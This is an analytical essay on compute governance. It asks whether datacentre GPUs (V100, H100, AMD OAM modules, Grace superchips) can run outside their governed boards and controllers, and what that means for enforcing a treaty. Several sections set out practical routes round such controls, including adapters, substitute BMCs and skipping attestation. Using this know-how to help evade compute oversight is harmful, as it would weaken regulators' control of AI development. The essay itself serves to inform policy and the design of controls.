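Small adapter boards that connect older SXM modules to a standard PCIe slot are cheap. The V100 dates from 2017 and uses SXM2, the second version of Nvidia's module format. In May 2026, Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now* reported that a YouTuber known as Hardware Haven had run a V100 module in a consumer PC. He paid about $100 each for the 16-gigabyte module and the adapter. The module was cheap mostly because it is hard to plug in. Hackaday put the PCIe version of the same GPU at $1,000 or more, although readers replied that they had found it for about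 $300.

Hardware Haven first ran gpt-oss-20b, a language model with about 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Tom's Hardware's *$200 'socketed' Nvidia AI GPU for servers hacked into a PCIe card*, the V100 produced 130 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while a newer AMD gaming card, the RX 7800 XT, produced about 90. Hardware Haven then compared the V100 with Nvidia's RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card, on a smaller Google model.

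| Test | V100 on adapter | RTX 3060 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at normal power settings | 108 tokens/s | 76 tokens/s |
| Power draw in that test | 293 W | 235 W |
| Speed with the GPU limited to 100 W | 95 tokens/s | 68 tokens/s |
| Power draw in that test | 170 W | 171 W |
| Power draw when idle | 45 W | 35 W |

The reading of 170 watts with the GPU limited to 100 watts suggests that the readings under load cover the whole computer. By these figures, the V100 produced about 14% more tokens for the same energy at normal settings, and about 40% more when he limited the power of both GPUs. The RTX 3060 is easy to beat because it is more than five years old, but a module that outperforms it is clearly working properly, and nothing in the results suggests that the V100 performs worse outside its server.

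In the capped test, Hardware Haven cut the V100's power limit from 300 watts to 100, and the card lost only 12% of its speed. The result comes from an old GPU running a small model, so it won't carry over exactly to an H100, but it suggests that a power cap set through the management controller would do little to restrict this kind of work.

The build had practical drawbacks. The adapter came without cooling, so Hardware Haven 3D-printed a duct and attached an 80-millimetre fan. The V100 has no display output, so the PC needs another graphics processor for its screen. Readers at both outlets point out that Nvidia has moved the V100 to its legacy drivers, so new versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on GPUs, will not support it.

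A blogger who writes as tymscar built something similar for about £200 and put the V100 beside an RTX 4080 gaming card. He measured the adapter's fan at 82 decibels. Once he could control the fan's speed, the V100 stayed below 50 °C with the fan set to 10%. The V100 sometimes vanished after a restart and came back only when he switched the machine off completely. He also had to use older versions of the driver, CUDA and the operating system kernel to make both GPUs work together. These faults are tolerable in a home computer, but dealing with them across a thousand such machines would take a technician a lot of time.

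The host computer can be very small. In *Solebox*, bbenchoff describes connecting a V100 module and adapter to a compact 16-core board that drew 11 watts without the GPU, and the system recognised the module.

Public documentation for the SXM format is scarce. In *S.X.M/specifications*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, a user who wanted to design his own V100 system couldn't find any. One reply told him that only server manufacturers could get the format and that he should use PCIe. Another answered, "tell that to the Chinese…" The second reply turned out to be more accurate, at least for the V100. The adapter tymscar bought cost about £50 and has no official support from Nvidia or anyone else.

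V100 modules matter here because they were built for a proprietary server board but needed little from it. An adapter supplied power and a PCIe connection, and the module computed at a useful speed without the old host's BMC or the GPU baseboard. The V100s themselves will be of little concern to anyone drafting a treaty in 2026.

### The H100 adapter

In 2024, a seller on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, advertised an adapter for SXM5, the version of the format that the H100 uses. The price was 114 yuan (about $16), reduced from 514. Connatser's *You can install Nvidia's fastest AI GPU into a PCIe slot* quotes the seller as saying that they "don't know if it's good or bad yet", so the listing is a poor basis for the article's headline. Zuhair's *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA's Top H100 AI GPUs* covers the same listing and notes that nobody had tested the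 board, so the two articles amount to one piece of evidence.

In the photographs, Zuhair counts four power connectors that can together carry 450 watts. The slot provides another 75, for a total of 525 watts, but the module can draw 700. It may still run on less power, since Nvidia's own H100 card runs the same generation of chip at 350 watts. The adapter also uses PCIe 4.0, which halves the H100's normal bandwidth to its host. It is harder to tell whether the adapter can supply the voltages and start-up signals the module expects. The HGX board runs on 48 to 54 volts, while graphics-card connectors in a PC supply 12. Norton and Ober don't explain the start-up signals.

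The A100, released between the V100 and the H100, uses SXM4 for its module version. In October 2025, a user complained on NVIDIA's developer forum that a computer with an A100 module on a PCIe adapter would start with one power cable attached but not with both. The complaint includes no measurement of useful work.

| Module | Published evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (SXM2) | Benchmarks from two home builds, and a third in which the system recognised the module | The module works on an adapter |
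| A100 (SXM4) | One user's complaint about a faulty start | Someone has tried it, perhaps with partial success |
| H100 (SXM5) | One sale listing with photographs | Someone made a board |

A working H100 on an adapter may well exist, and someone may have shown one on a Chinese forum or video site. The motive to build one is far stronger than it was for the V100, whose adapters serve bargain hunters, because an H100 is valuable enough to justify a proper engineering effort. Until someone publishes a test, though, the public case that an H100 can run this way rests on analogy with the V100.

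Connatser points out that Nvidia has so far introduced a new version of SXM with every generation, and that a module almost always works only with its own version. An adapter for the H100 would therefore probably not work with a B200. Somebody would have to develop a new adapter, along with a power supply that can support the B200, which can draw 1,000 watts.

Detaching an SXM module is easier than running it on an adapter. Lenovo's *Install an SXM GPU* is a service page for trained technicians replacing single modules. Most owners would still do better to move the whole HGX board. An adapter makes sense for someone who has only a few modules, can't get a suitable chassis, or wants to spread the GPUs over many small hosts that are hard to detect.

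### What eight GPUs lose without NVLink

Eight H100 modules on eight adapters have the same processors and memory as before, but they are connected only by PCIe. In the simplest form of joint training, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each batch, each GPU has its own gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. The GPUs have to average these gradients before updating the model, or their copies would no longer match.

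At two bytes per gradient, each GPU training a model with 8 billion parameters has 16 gigabytes of gradients to average. The standard efficient method arranges the GPUs in a ring.

1. Each GPU divides its gradients into eight blocks of 2 gigabytes.
2. In each of seven rounds, every GPU sends one block to its neighbour, which adds its own values to what arrives. At the end, each GPU holds the complete total for one block.
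3. In seven more rounds, the GPUs pass the completed blocks around the ring until all of them have all eight.

Each GPU has sent fourteen blocks of 2 gigabytes, or 28 gigabytes. In general, with N GPUs and S gigabytes of gradients, each GPU sends 2 × (N − 1)/N × S.

Vendors often quote link speeds with both directions added together, as in the 900 gigabytes a second for the H100's NVLink. This calculation requires the one-way rate, which SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives as 450 gigabytes a second.

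| Connection | Ideal one-way rate | Time to send 28 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an H100 board | 450 GB/s | 0.06 s |
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | 64 GB/s | 0.44 s |
| PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes | 32 GB/s | 0.88 s |
| 400-gigabit network, one GPU per computer | 50 GB/s | 0.56 s |
| 10-gigabit office network, one GPU per computer | 1.25 GB/s | 22 s |

How much this slows training depends on how long the GPUs compute between exchanges. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. If each H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly 40% of its theoretical peak for ordinary 16-bit training, and processes 4,096 tokens before an exchange, the computation takes 0.49 seconds. The whole step, including the exchange, takes 0.55 seconds with NVLink and 0.93 seconds with PCIe 5.0. Training therefore runs at about 60% of its NVLink speed with PCIe 5.0, and at about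 40% with PCIe 4.0.

The owner can reduce the slowdown by exchanging gradients less often. With 16,384 tokens per GPU between exchanges, training over PCIe 5.0 would run at about 84% of its NVLink speed, and over PCIe 4.0 at about 71%. This helps only up to a point, because less frequent exchanges mean larger batches, and beyond some batch size the extra examples in each step improve the model very little. Training software can also reduce some of the delay by sending the first gradients while the GPU is still computing the rest.

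Real PCIe connections fall short of the ideal rates. Eight GPUs with full-width links need 128 PCIe lanes, far more than a desktop CPU provides. The small board in bbenchoff's build has a full-length slot with only half the lanes connected. Transfers can also slow down when a GPU sends and receives at once, as it does when averaging gradients. In December 2025, a user on NVIDIA's forum reported that two-way traffic slowed transfers from the host to the GPU by 56%. This was one user's system, but the fault would directly affect the ring method.

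Putting GPUs in separate slots slows training more for larger models. Training stores several values per parameter besides the gradients, so even an 8-billion-parameter model can exceed the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU unless the GPUs divide some of these values among themselves. With much larger models, developers often split individual layers across GPUs. The GPUs must then exchange partial results several times within each layer, and they can do little until the results arrive. A relocated HGX board is much more useful for this work than the same eight modules in separate slots.

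#### Measurements of the loss

Published comparisons of PCIe and SXM versions don't isolate the effect of NVLink. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces PCIe A100 Accelerator* noted that the A100 card had the same peak performance as the module but would be somewhat slower in practice because of its 250-watt limit. Hyperstack, a cloud company, also reports that the A100 module outperforms the card. But the module can draw 400 watts, so its advantage may come from the extra power as well as NVLink.

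The H100 comparison is even less useful for this purpose. According to Lenovo Press, the 80-gigabyte card has 456 tensor cores, the units that do most of the AI arithmetic, while the module has 528. The module's memory is also about two-thirds faster. The module keeps these advantages on an adapter. If the adapter supplies enough power, a benchmark of the H100 card would therefore understate what the adapted module can do alone, and it would be little help in predicting how eight of them would train together.

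A useful test would run the same eight modules first on an HGX board and then on adapters. The closest evidence is an informal account from a Tom's Hardware reader who used several cryptocurrency-mining cards based on the V100. One card was very fast, two together were acceptable, and three together were extremely slow. Nvidia restricted the PCIe connection on those cards, so these results overstate the problem. The reader found that transfer speed between cards soon became a limit with ordinary V100s too, but gave no figures. The calculation above is therefore a better guide than any of the measurements, if its assumptions are roughly right.

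### Work that fits on one GPU

A model that fits in one GPU's memory hardly uses the links when it answers questions. The owner copies the model onto the GPU once, which takes half a second for 16 gigabytes at the ideal PCIe 4.0 rate. The GPU then reads the parameters from its own memory for each token, and only the text of the question and answer crosses PCIe. This explains why Hardware Haven's V100 did so well on an adapter, since the module's memory runs at 900 gigabytes a second with or without NVLink.

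PCIe can be fast enough even for a model split across two GPUs, if each GPU holds a run of consecutive layers. The first GPU then sends the second only the output of its last layer, typically about 10 kilobytes per token for a mid-sized model, compared with the 28 gigabytes in the training example.

On his PC, tymscar ran a 27-billion-parameter model, compressed to about 19 gigabytes, with half on the V100 and half on the RTX 4080. The V100 would need about 10.6 milliseconds to read its half from memory, and the RTX 4080, at 736 gigabytes a second, would need about 12.9. If reading memory were the only delay, the pair could produce about 43 tokens a second, but he measured about 32. By this rough estimate, the PCIe connection and all other sources of delay together reduced the speed by only about a quarter, even with two different generations of GPU in a home computer.

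With this arrangement, only one GPU works at a time when there is a single user, so adding GPUs makes room for a larger model without making the answers faster. A service with many users can keep all the GPUs busy by sending different requests through them in turn. An owner who needs a very large model to answer one user quickly has to split each layer across GPUs, and then the slow links between them matter again.

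Some training also sends little enough data to run well over PCIe. A developer can freeze a model and train a small set of additional parameters. If these amount to 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model, the eight GPUs in the example each send only 0.28 gigabytes, which takes about 0.009 seconds over PCIe 4.0. The links would barely slow a developer who customised a model this way on relocated single GPUs. Controls in the host would therefore lose their ability to limit the running or adapting of existing models before they lost their ability to limit the training of large new ones.

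## OAM accelerators and the open baseboard standard

The interface of an OAM module is public. Baidu, Facebook and Microsoft led the work on the standard within the Open Compute Project, according to TechTouchAsia's *Inspur, Baidu launch world’s first OAI-compliant open AI computing solution* (2019). It covers the module and a universal baseboard (UBB), which typically carries eight modules, powers them, and connects them to one another and to the host. Someone building a substitute host for an OAM module therefore starts with information that owners of SXM modules have to work out for themselves. The advantage is limited, because the standard leaves many details to each vendor and the V100 adapters suggest that a secret interface is a weak barrier anyway.

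### What the standard fixes

The Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*, dated March 2023, describes the module's side of the interface.

| Part of the interface | What the standard sets | What each vendor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Size and connectors | A 102 × 170 mm board with two connectors of a named type | How much heatsink pressure the chip can bear |
| Power | Up to 1,000 watts at 44 to 59.5 volts | Whether to use an extra 12-volt supply, and what each power-saving level does |
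| Link to the host | One or two 16-lane links, for example PCIe 5.0 or 6.0 | Whether to use another protocol |
| Links between modules | Up to seven per module, and four standard layouts | The protocol, the number of links in use, and whether to follow a standard layout |
| Management | A common set of signals, and standard messages for sensors, errors and firmware updates | The voltage of some signals, and any private management links between modules |

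The document also includes the power sequencing, which Nvidia's public HGX specification doesn't explain. The Open Compute Project advises designers to also check each module's own specification and work closely with the supplier on power. In its example, a module can draw twice its rated power for up to 20 microseconds, so a host that can deliver a steady 1,000 watts might still trip the module's protection during a peak.

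Many modules have bare silicon under the heatsink, and uneven pressure can damage it. An owner can avoid this by moving each module with its heatsink attached, if the new host has room.

The links between modules are the hardest part to standardise. Facebook's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* explains that different neural networks benefit from different layouts, so the standard offers several. In the simplest, each of the eight modules links directly to the other seven, using 28 links in all. The links run through the baseboard, and some modules read a setting on the board to find out which layout it has. A module on a board with the wrong layout might compute normally but fail to reach some of its neighbours.

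### A standard that is losing ground

The Open Compute Project's *OCP-SVR-OAI-Open_Accelerator_Infrastructure* (2024) reproduces the group's own version history, in which the latest release is 2.0, from 2023. Vendors still use that release. For example, Supermicro's *Instinct™ MI350 Series/MI325X* advertises systems with UBB 2.0 boards.

The same document, written in August 2024, reports a noticeable drop in the group's activity. The newest accelerators needed more power than the standard allowed, big customers wanted custom designs, and manufacturers had begun to design whole racks at once. PCIe cards were also becoming powerful enough to replace modules that draw less than a kilowatt. The group called the trend towards custom designs "antithetical to what our community wants" and proposed a survey, a workshop and a new roadmap. In May 2024, the Open Compute Project still listed the group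 on its page about server projects. Its more recent *Server* page doesn't include the group among the sub-projects it describes, so a new version of the standard seems unlikely soon.

AMD describes its MI355X as an OAM module with a typical power of 1,400 watts, which is 40% above the limit in the March 2023 specification. A host built to that specification could at best run the MI355X at reduced power.

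### Which accelerators follow it

In a brochure for its Instinct line of data-centre accelerators, AMD (2025) lists the MI250, MI250X, MI300X, MI325X, MI350X and MI355X as OAM modules. The line also includes the MI210, which is a PCIe card, and the MI300A, which fits a socket. Intel's *Habana Deep Learning Solutions Support OCP OAM Specification* states that the company's Gaudi and Gaudi2 accelerators support the standard.

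Chinese companies have taken part in the OAM standard from early on. Baidu and the server maker Inspur announced a liquid-cooled rack for OAM modules in 2019, and Inspur and H3C, another Chinese server maker, are among the contributors to the 2.0 module specification. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Open Acceleration Specification AI Server Design Guide (2023)* summarises a Chinese guide to designing servers around OAM modules and universal baseboards. This is good evidence that Chinese companies can build the hosts, but it doesn't establish which Chinese accelerators fit them. A regulator would have to check that with each accelerator's maker.

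### AMD boards in HGX-sized chassis

For an owner with eight AMD modules, the open module interface may matter less than the interface of the whole board. AMD sells the MI300X in sets of eight on its own universal baseboard (UBB), which it says has "industry-standard HGX host connectors". When Nvidia contributed its HGX specification, the Open Compute Project announced that it would base the physical design of UBB 2.0 on that specification. AMD lists the later MI350X board at 417 × 553 mm, which is within a millimetre of the HGX board's length and width.

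In 2022, Supermicro announced a "Universal GPU" system whose chassis would take either AMD's MI250 or a board with four Nvidia A100s. This was a sales announcement for a supported product, so it doesn't mean a customer can swap one company's board for the other's without changing firmware, cables or cooling.

Power again limits the choice of host. Boston India's *Unboxing the Supermicro AS-8125GS-TNMR2 with AMD Instinct MI300X* (2024) gives the MI300X a peak power of 750 watts, so eight of them need 6,000 watts. A chassis designed for the H100 board's maximum of 6,860 watts would have 860 watts left for the rest of the board. Eight MI355Xs need 11,200 watts, which is more than the same chassis was designed for.

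Taking the board out looks easy. In the Supermicro server that Boston India unpacked, a technician undoes two screws on each side, pulls down the handles and slides out the tray, with a second person to help carry it.

AMD's board also has a small removable card, which ServeTheHome's *This is the AMD SMC for its Instinct UBB* shows at the opposite end from the host connectors. The card appears to be AMD's counterpart to the HMC. If so, it would have much the same strengths and weaknesses as a place to put a regulator's rule.

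### One vendor's module on another vendor's board

The standard was intended to let different companies' modules and baseboards work together. For at least a few years, an owner could buy a baseboard from a company other than the accelerator's maker. ServeTheHome's *Inspur OAM UBB Sets New Accelerator Platform Standard* describes Inspur's 2019 universal baseboard, which supported several link layouts and came in a reference system with power and air cooling. That board is much older than the MI300X, so its existence is not evidence that an MI300X would run on it.

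A module might well start on another vendor's board of the same generation, because the connectors, main power supply and host link follow common rules. Full operation is much less certain, because the board has to provide the right voltage for the management signals and a link layout that the module supports, and its controller needs firmware that can read the module's sensors and respond to its faults. Modules from two vendors couldn't exchange data directly if their links used different protocols, and AMD's modules use its own protocol, Infinity Fabric. Intel and AMD both support the standard, but that doesn't show that a Gaudi2 would work on an AMD board. Until someone publishes a test of that combination, it is safer to assume that each module needs a board designed or adapted for it.

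Server makers routinely adapt boards. Inspur said in 2019 that integrating an accelerator into a system typically took six to twelve months, which the standard was meant to shorten. A state or a large company could pay for even a full year of this work, but for an owner with a handful of modules it would probably cost more than the modules were worth.

### Running a single OAM module

A board for one module can be much simpler than a universal baseboard because it doesn't need links to other modules. It still has to provide power, cooling, a host connection and the basic control signals. The published specification is most useful for this kind of board.

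A single module can also run a large model. The MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with about 80 billion parameters at two bytes each, with some memory left over. An 80-gigabyte H100 can hold a model less than half that size. As with Nvidia's GPUs, running a model that fits in one module's memory makes little use of the links between modules.

Two AMD MI300X modules lose little bandwidth between them when they are removed from their baseboard. The board has no switch chips, so a single direct link connects any two modules. AMD rates each link at 64 gigabytes a second each way, or 128 in total. The module's PCIe connection has the same theoretical one-way rate. Two MI300Xs that each had 16 gigabytes of gradients to average would take 0.25 seconds over either connection.

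In a group of eight, each module on the baseboard can use its seven links at once, so at ideal rates it could send the 28 gigabytes in the earlier training example in about 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.44 seconds over PCIe.

#### Whether anyone does this

The documents from AMD, Intel and the Open Compute Project cover supported servers, so they don't show whether anyone has run OAM modules on improvised hosts. If published OAM builds turn out to be rarer than builds with V100 modules, technical difficulty could be one reason, since OAM modules need a high-voltage supply and strong cooling, and the vendor's firmware may expect a particular baseboard. But several of these problems also apply to SXM modules, and an OAM builder has a public specification to work from.

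Low demand seems the better explanation. Once someone had worked out the V100's interface, anyone could buy an adapter for about £50. Selling adapters made sense because plenty of hobbyists wanted a $100 GPU that runs Nvidia's widely used software. A seller of OAM adapters would need a similar supply of cheap used modules, but AMD sells the MI300X to data centres eight at a time. People who want a single AMD accelerator can also buy a PCIe card instead.

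This shouldn't reassure a regulator much. Demand for adapters could rise quickly if data centres sold off old AMD boards, or if a treaty gave owners a reason to move them. The published interface would save the first adapter maker some work. Keeping it secret would have delayed the first design but wouldn't have made later copies any harder to produce.

### Whether the standard could require an approved controller

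The 2.0 module specification has detailed security requirements, but none requires a module to check its baseboard or controller. Every module must support secure boot, in which permanent code in the chip verifies the firmware's signature each time the module starts. The module must also be able to block older firmware. If the vendor used this feature to block every version without a particular governance rule, an owner who had installed firmware with the rule would find it harder to undo than a rule in Nvidia's HMC.

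The Open Compute Project only recommends attestation for OAM modules, and an unmanaged host could skip it anyway. The baseboard uses unauthenticated electrical signals to reduce a module's power in stages or hold it in reset. The module will therefore respond to the owner's replacement board just as it would to a governing one.

One of the security rules is poorly suited to a treaty. Vendors must disable remote access to the debugging features that can read a module's memory or change how its programs run. They may allow someone with physical access to turn these features back on. The rule protects a data centre from remote hackers, but a regulator's main adversary is the owner, who has physical access to the module.

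An open standard could still include a lock. Secure boot uses a published method and depends only on keeping the signing key secret. An accelerator module could likewise refuse to compute without a signed licence that an approved controller had to renew, and publishing the rules of the check wouldn't help anyone forge the licence. The Open Compute Project's *New Open Accelerator Infrastructure (OAI) Sub-Project to Launch within the OCP Server* included a Secure Control Module in the original plan for managing racks and systems, and that module might have been a natural place to put the controller's part of the check.

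The other half of the lock would have to be in the accelerator, so each vendor would need to build it. The standard is voluntary, and a company could leave out the lock and still make modules that fit the same boards. The large customers would have to agree too, because the group warned in 2024 that a specification written without them would struggle to be adopted. Those customers own most of the machines the lock would restrict. A government could overcome their reluctance by making the lock a condition of sale, but it could then impose the same condition on SXM modules, whose interface only Nvidia controls.

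## Grace superchips and rack-scale systems, where GPU, CPU and board are one unit

An owner who moves an HGX or OAM board has to find new host CPUs, but in Nvidia's Grace machines the CPU shares a board with the GPUs and moves with them. Grace is Nvidia's data-centre CPU, and Nvidia calls a Grace joined to one or more GPUs a superchip. The oldest kind, the GH200, runs in ordinary servers and desktop computers. The newer kinds fill whole racks and depend on the rack for power, cooling and the fast links between GPUs.

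This dependence makes it unattractive to take the GPUs away from their controllers. Taking the controllers away from the GPUs may be much easier.

### From one superchip to a rack of 72 GPUs

The GH200 joins one Grace CPU to one Hopper GPU. ServeTheHome's *Supermicro ARS-111GL-NHR Power Consumption* describes an air-cooled server, one rack unit high, in which the CPU, GPU and memory share a single package. Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer ARS-111GL-NHR-LCC* lists 480 gigabytes of CPU memory and 96 gigabytes of GPU memory for a liquid-cooled version. The link between the two processors carries 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as a full-width PCIe 5.0 connection, so the GPU can make good use of the CPU's memory as well as its own.

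The GB200 has two Blackwell GPUs for each Grace CPU, and all three sit on what SemiAnalysis calls the Bianca board. The best-known form of the GB200 is the NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs form one NVLink group. Nvidia's own version of the rack, the DGX GB200, has 18 compute trays, each with two CPUs and four GPUs, and nine trays of NVSwitch chips (NVIDIA, 2025). Unlike an HGX board, which carries its own switches, the NVL72 has them in separate trays, connected to the GPUs by more than 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack.

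NVIDIA redesigned the rack around these connections and gave the design to the Open Compute Project in 2024. When a technician slides in a tray, its connectors for power, coolant and NVLink engage at the back. The connectors and frame have to withstand about 6,000 pounds of mating force, so NVIDIA added more than 100 pounds of steel. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts. Power shelves convert the incoming supply to 50 or 51 volts, and a bus bar carries it to the trays. Liquid flows through cold plates on the CPUs and GPUs, while fans cool the drives and network cards.

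The GB300 NVL72 uses the same arrangement with newer GPUs. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a set of conference slides by an Nvidia mechanical engineer, gives one rack layout and one tray diagram for both generations. Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, which Nvidia began shipping in August 2026, pair a new CPU, Vera, with a new GPU, Rubin. According to Nvidia, these racks also cool the bus bar with liquid and store 20 times more energy to keep the power steady. Nvidia also plans to contribute this rack and its tray improvements to the Open Compute Project.

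### The smallest unit that works

In an NVL72, the compute tray is the smallest unit that Nvidia describes as a complete computer. Each tray runs its own operating system and has a boot drive, network cards, a BMC module and an HMC. In the DGX GB200 guide, HMC stands for "host management controller", but the controller does much the same job as on an HGX board. The tray lacks only a power supply and a source of coolant.

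Half a tray may be enough for a working computer. NVIDIA describes compute trays with "one or two compute boards", so one Grace CPU with two GPUs appears to be a normal configuration, at least in a tray meant for it. A single Blackwell GPU has no module of its own to unplug, so an owner who wanted just one would have to desolder it from the board or move the CPU and the other GPU with it.

Manufacturers' service pages indicate which parts technicians expect to remove. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* covers small parts, and Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* covers the larger parts of a GB300 NVL72 rack. Lenovo's *Remove the GB200-NVL4 board* and *Remove the system I/O board (DCSCM)* are for a smaller liquid-cooled machine, whose GB200 board has four GPUs.

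| Part | Machine | What the maker documents |
|---|---|---|
| Power supplies, power-shelf management modules and cache drives | DGX GB200 | Replacement procedures in the service manual |
| Compute tray and bus bar | Lenovo's GB300 NVL72 rack | Replacement by trained technicians only |
| Board with the CPUs and GPUs | Lenovo's four-GPU GB200 tray | Removal with special jigs, a torque wrench and care around the water loop |
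| BMC module | Lenovo's four-GPU GB200 tray | Removal with several of the same tools |

Lenovo's four-GPU machine is also evidence that Blackwell superchips don't always need an NVL72 rack. The tools for removing its board include a fixture for an "NVLink interposer board", which presumably links the four GPUs directly to one another. But Nvidia designed that board to work alone, and a tray removed from an NVL72 rack may not work without the rack's switches.

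### Superchips outside their intended chassis

The best-documented conversion involves a machine with two GH200s. Tom's Hardware's *Dev gambles on 'obviously fake' $8K Grace Hopper system* reports that a developer, David Noel Ng, saw it on Reddit for €10,000 and offered €7,000. The seller appeared to be a legitimate dealer in server equipment. Somebody had already converted the machine from liquid to air cooling, and it no longer fitted a rack. It ran from a 3,000-watt supply that converted mains power to 48 volts, and it was dusty, hot and extremely noisy.

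Ng restored liquid cooling with four inexpensive desktop PC coolers, two custom-milled copper parts, about a kilogram of 3D-printed parts and some soldering under a microscope. He says he can now run 235-billion-parameter models at home. Tom's Hardware puts the usual price of such a system at about $80,000.

A skilled hobbyist could evidently keep two GH200s running at home without the original chassis or cooling. The integrated CPU probably helped, because Ng didn't have to find a host that recognised the GPUs. But the article doesn't mention whether the machine kept its BMC, so it isn't evidence that a GH200 can run without one.

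Businesses also put superchips in desktop machines. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's first CPU+GPU chips come to AI workstation desktop PCs* describes GH200 workstations from GPTshop.ai, which start at $41,500 and use quiet PC fans from Noctua. Nomad76's *NVIDIA Announces DGX Spark and DGX Station Personal AI Computers* describes Nvidia's own desktop design, the DGX Station, which uses the Blackwell Ultra platform, the generation found in the GB300. Other computer makers build the DGX Station, so Nvidia isn't the only company that knows how to power and cool one of these superchips.

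Nobody appears to have published a similar conversion of a GB200 or GB300 tray. These machines are newer and far more expensive, and few have reached the second-hand market. An owner trying to evade a treaty would have a stronger motive than Ng, but would also find the conversion harder.

### What a tray loses without its rack

A removed tray needs pumped coolant, equipment to get rid of the heat, and fittings that match its connectors. Nvidia says more than 40 companies build infrastructure for its Blackwell systems, including makers of pumps, manifolds and couplings, so Nvidia is not the only source of these parts. Converting the tray to air cooling would be much harder because it is only one rack unit (about 44 millimetres) high, which leaves little room for heatsinks.

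A compute tray at full load could also produce around three times as much heat as Ng's machine, which he cooled with PC parts. Dividing the rack's 120 kilowatts among its 18 compute trays gives 6.7 kilowatts each, which is somewhat too high because the switch trays draw part of the total. Ng's two superchips have a combined limit of 2 kilowatts.

Power should be less of an obstacle, because an owner who has the rack also has its power shelves. The DGX GB200 has eight, and each takes in up to 33 kilowatts, enough for four trays. An ordinary PC power supply couldn't run one tray, which draws 6.7 kilowatts at 50 volts, or more than 130 amps. The new site would also need a substantial electricity connection and somebody competent to install it.

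The loss of NVLink is harder to repair. Nvidia lists 57.6 terabits a second each way for each of the nine switch trays and 900 gigabytes a second each way for each of the 72 GPUs. Each set adds up to about 65 terabytes a second each way. If both figures are right, every NVLink connection between GPUs goes through the switch trays, leaving none to link the four GPUs in a compute tray directly. A compute tray removed from the rack would therefore lose NVLink even between its own GPUs.

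The GPUs could still exchange data through the CPUs. Each GPU has a fast link to its Grace CPU, and Norton puts the connection between the two Grace CPUs at about 150 gigabytes a second. He may be counting both directions together, in which case the one-way rate would be half that. The tray also has four network cards, one per GPU, each carrying 400 gigabits a second.

In the earlier training example, every GPU had 16 gigabytes of gradients to average with its neighbours. In a ring of four GPUs, each sends 24 gigabytes.

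| Route between the four GPUs | Ideal one-way rate | Time to send 24 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, through the rack's switches | 900 GB/s | 0.03 s |
| Through the two Grace CPUs | 75 to 150 GB/s | 0.16 to 0.32 s |
| Through the tray's network cards | 50 GB/s | 0.48 s |

The middle row assumes that the link between the CPUs is the slowest part of the route and that the training software can use it well. Even so, a lone tray should do about as well as a few GPUs in good PCIe slots, or a little better. It would be a powerful machine for running or adapting a medium-sized model.

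For the largest models the loss is far greater. Four GPUs have one-eighteenth of the rack's GPU memory, and developers who split each layer of a model across dozens of GPUs rely on NVLink throughout the work. An owner could connect many loose trays through their network cards, as data centres already do between racks, but each GPU would then have one-eighteenth of its NVLink bandwidth. (NVIDIA advertises NVLink as 36 times faster than this kind of network, but that figure adds both directions for NVLink and counts only one for the network.)

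Nvidia also claims that the larger and faster NVLink group can speed up training of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model by as much as 4 times and inference by as much as 30 times. These are Nvidia's best-case figures against older eight-GPU systems, and the newer GPUs may account for some of the gain. They don't measure how much performance a GB200 tray would lose outside its rack.

A lone compute tray might not compute at all without a software change. NVIDIA tells administrators to start the switch trays before the compute trays, because otherwise the trays may have trouble communicating and need a restart. A compute tray can apparently start without its switches, then, but it is unclear from this warning whether its GPUs will accept work if no switch ever responds.

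Moving the complete rack avoids all these losses. But each compute tray has its own BMC, so the governing controllers would move with the GPUs. The owner would still have to replace or disable them, and after doing so would have little reason to move the rack except to hide it.

### The BMC's part in starting the machine

An owner may not be able to remove the governing BMC and keep using the machine. The NVL72 trays derive from MGX, Nvidia's family of modular server designs, and in MGX machines the BMC helps switch on the main hardware.

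Axiado, which sells BMC chips and plug-in controller cards, quotes Nvidia's MGX specification on the power-on sequence. The BMC enables standby power to the board that holds the CPU and GPUs, and releases a control chip on that board from reset. The BMC can then enable main power, and the CPU starts. This account is second-hand and describes a broad family of servers, so details may differ in the NVL72. It fits Olberding's code for the GB200, in which the host BMC also helps switch on the hardware.

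If the specification applies to an NVL72 tray, a tray with no BMC will stay off. The public documents on HGX boards are less clear on this point.

This lets the controller stop the machine from starting. Axiado warns that an attacker who interferes with the start-up signals could prevent the CPU from booting. A regulator could use the same dependence through a governing BMC that does not enable the main power once a licence has expired. The BMC in the DGX GB200 already has a setting that keeps a tray off after a power cut until somebody switches it on.

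### An order of signals is not a lock

A machine that needs a BMC doesn't necessarily need the one that enforces the controls. Power sequencing protects electronics, which can fail or behave unpredictably if their supplies come on in the wrong order. That order doesn't depend on which company made the controller, so any controller that produces the right signals at the right time will start the board, whatever other software it runs.

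In a typical cryptographic check, the board would send the controller a new random number at each start. The controller would sign it with a secret key, and the board would start only if that key was approved. Recording earlier starts wouldn't be enough to build a substitute controller, because the recordings wouldn't contain the signature for the next number. To get past the check, the owner would have to extract the key, obtain an approved controller, or defeat the part of the board that checks the signature.

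Nvidia's public documents describe an order of signals for MGX machines, but no check in which the GPUs or their board require proof from the BMC. It is therefore reasonable to infer that an NVL72 tray would start with an ordinary BMC module in place of a governing one, though an undocumented check could exist. Testing both modules in one tray could settle the question.

The DGX GB200 protects its controllers' firmware with cryptographic signatures, and an administrator can query the signature type for both the BMC and the HMC. These signatures don't stop the GPUs from working alongside a different controller that has genuine firmware.

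Even a board that accepted only BMCs with Nvidia's signature would be little help to a regulator, because Nvidia's ordinary firmware carries that signature too.

#### How much an outsider would have to work out

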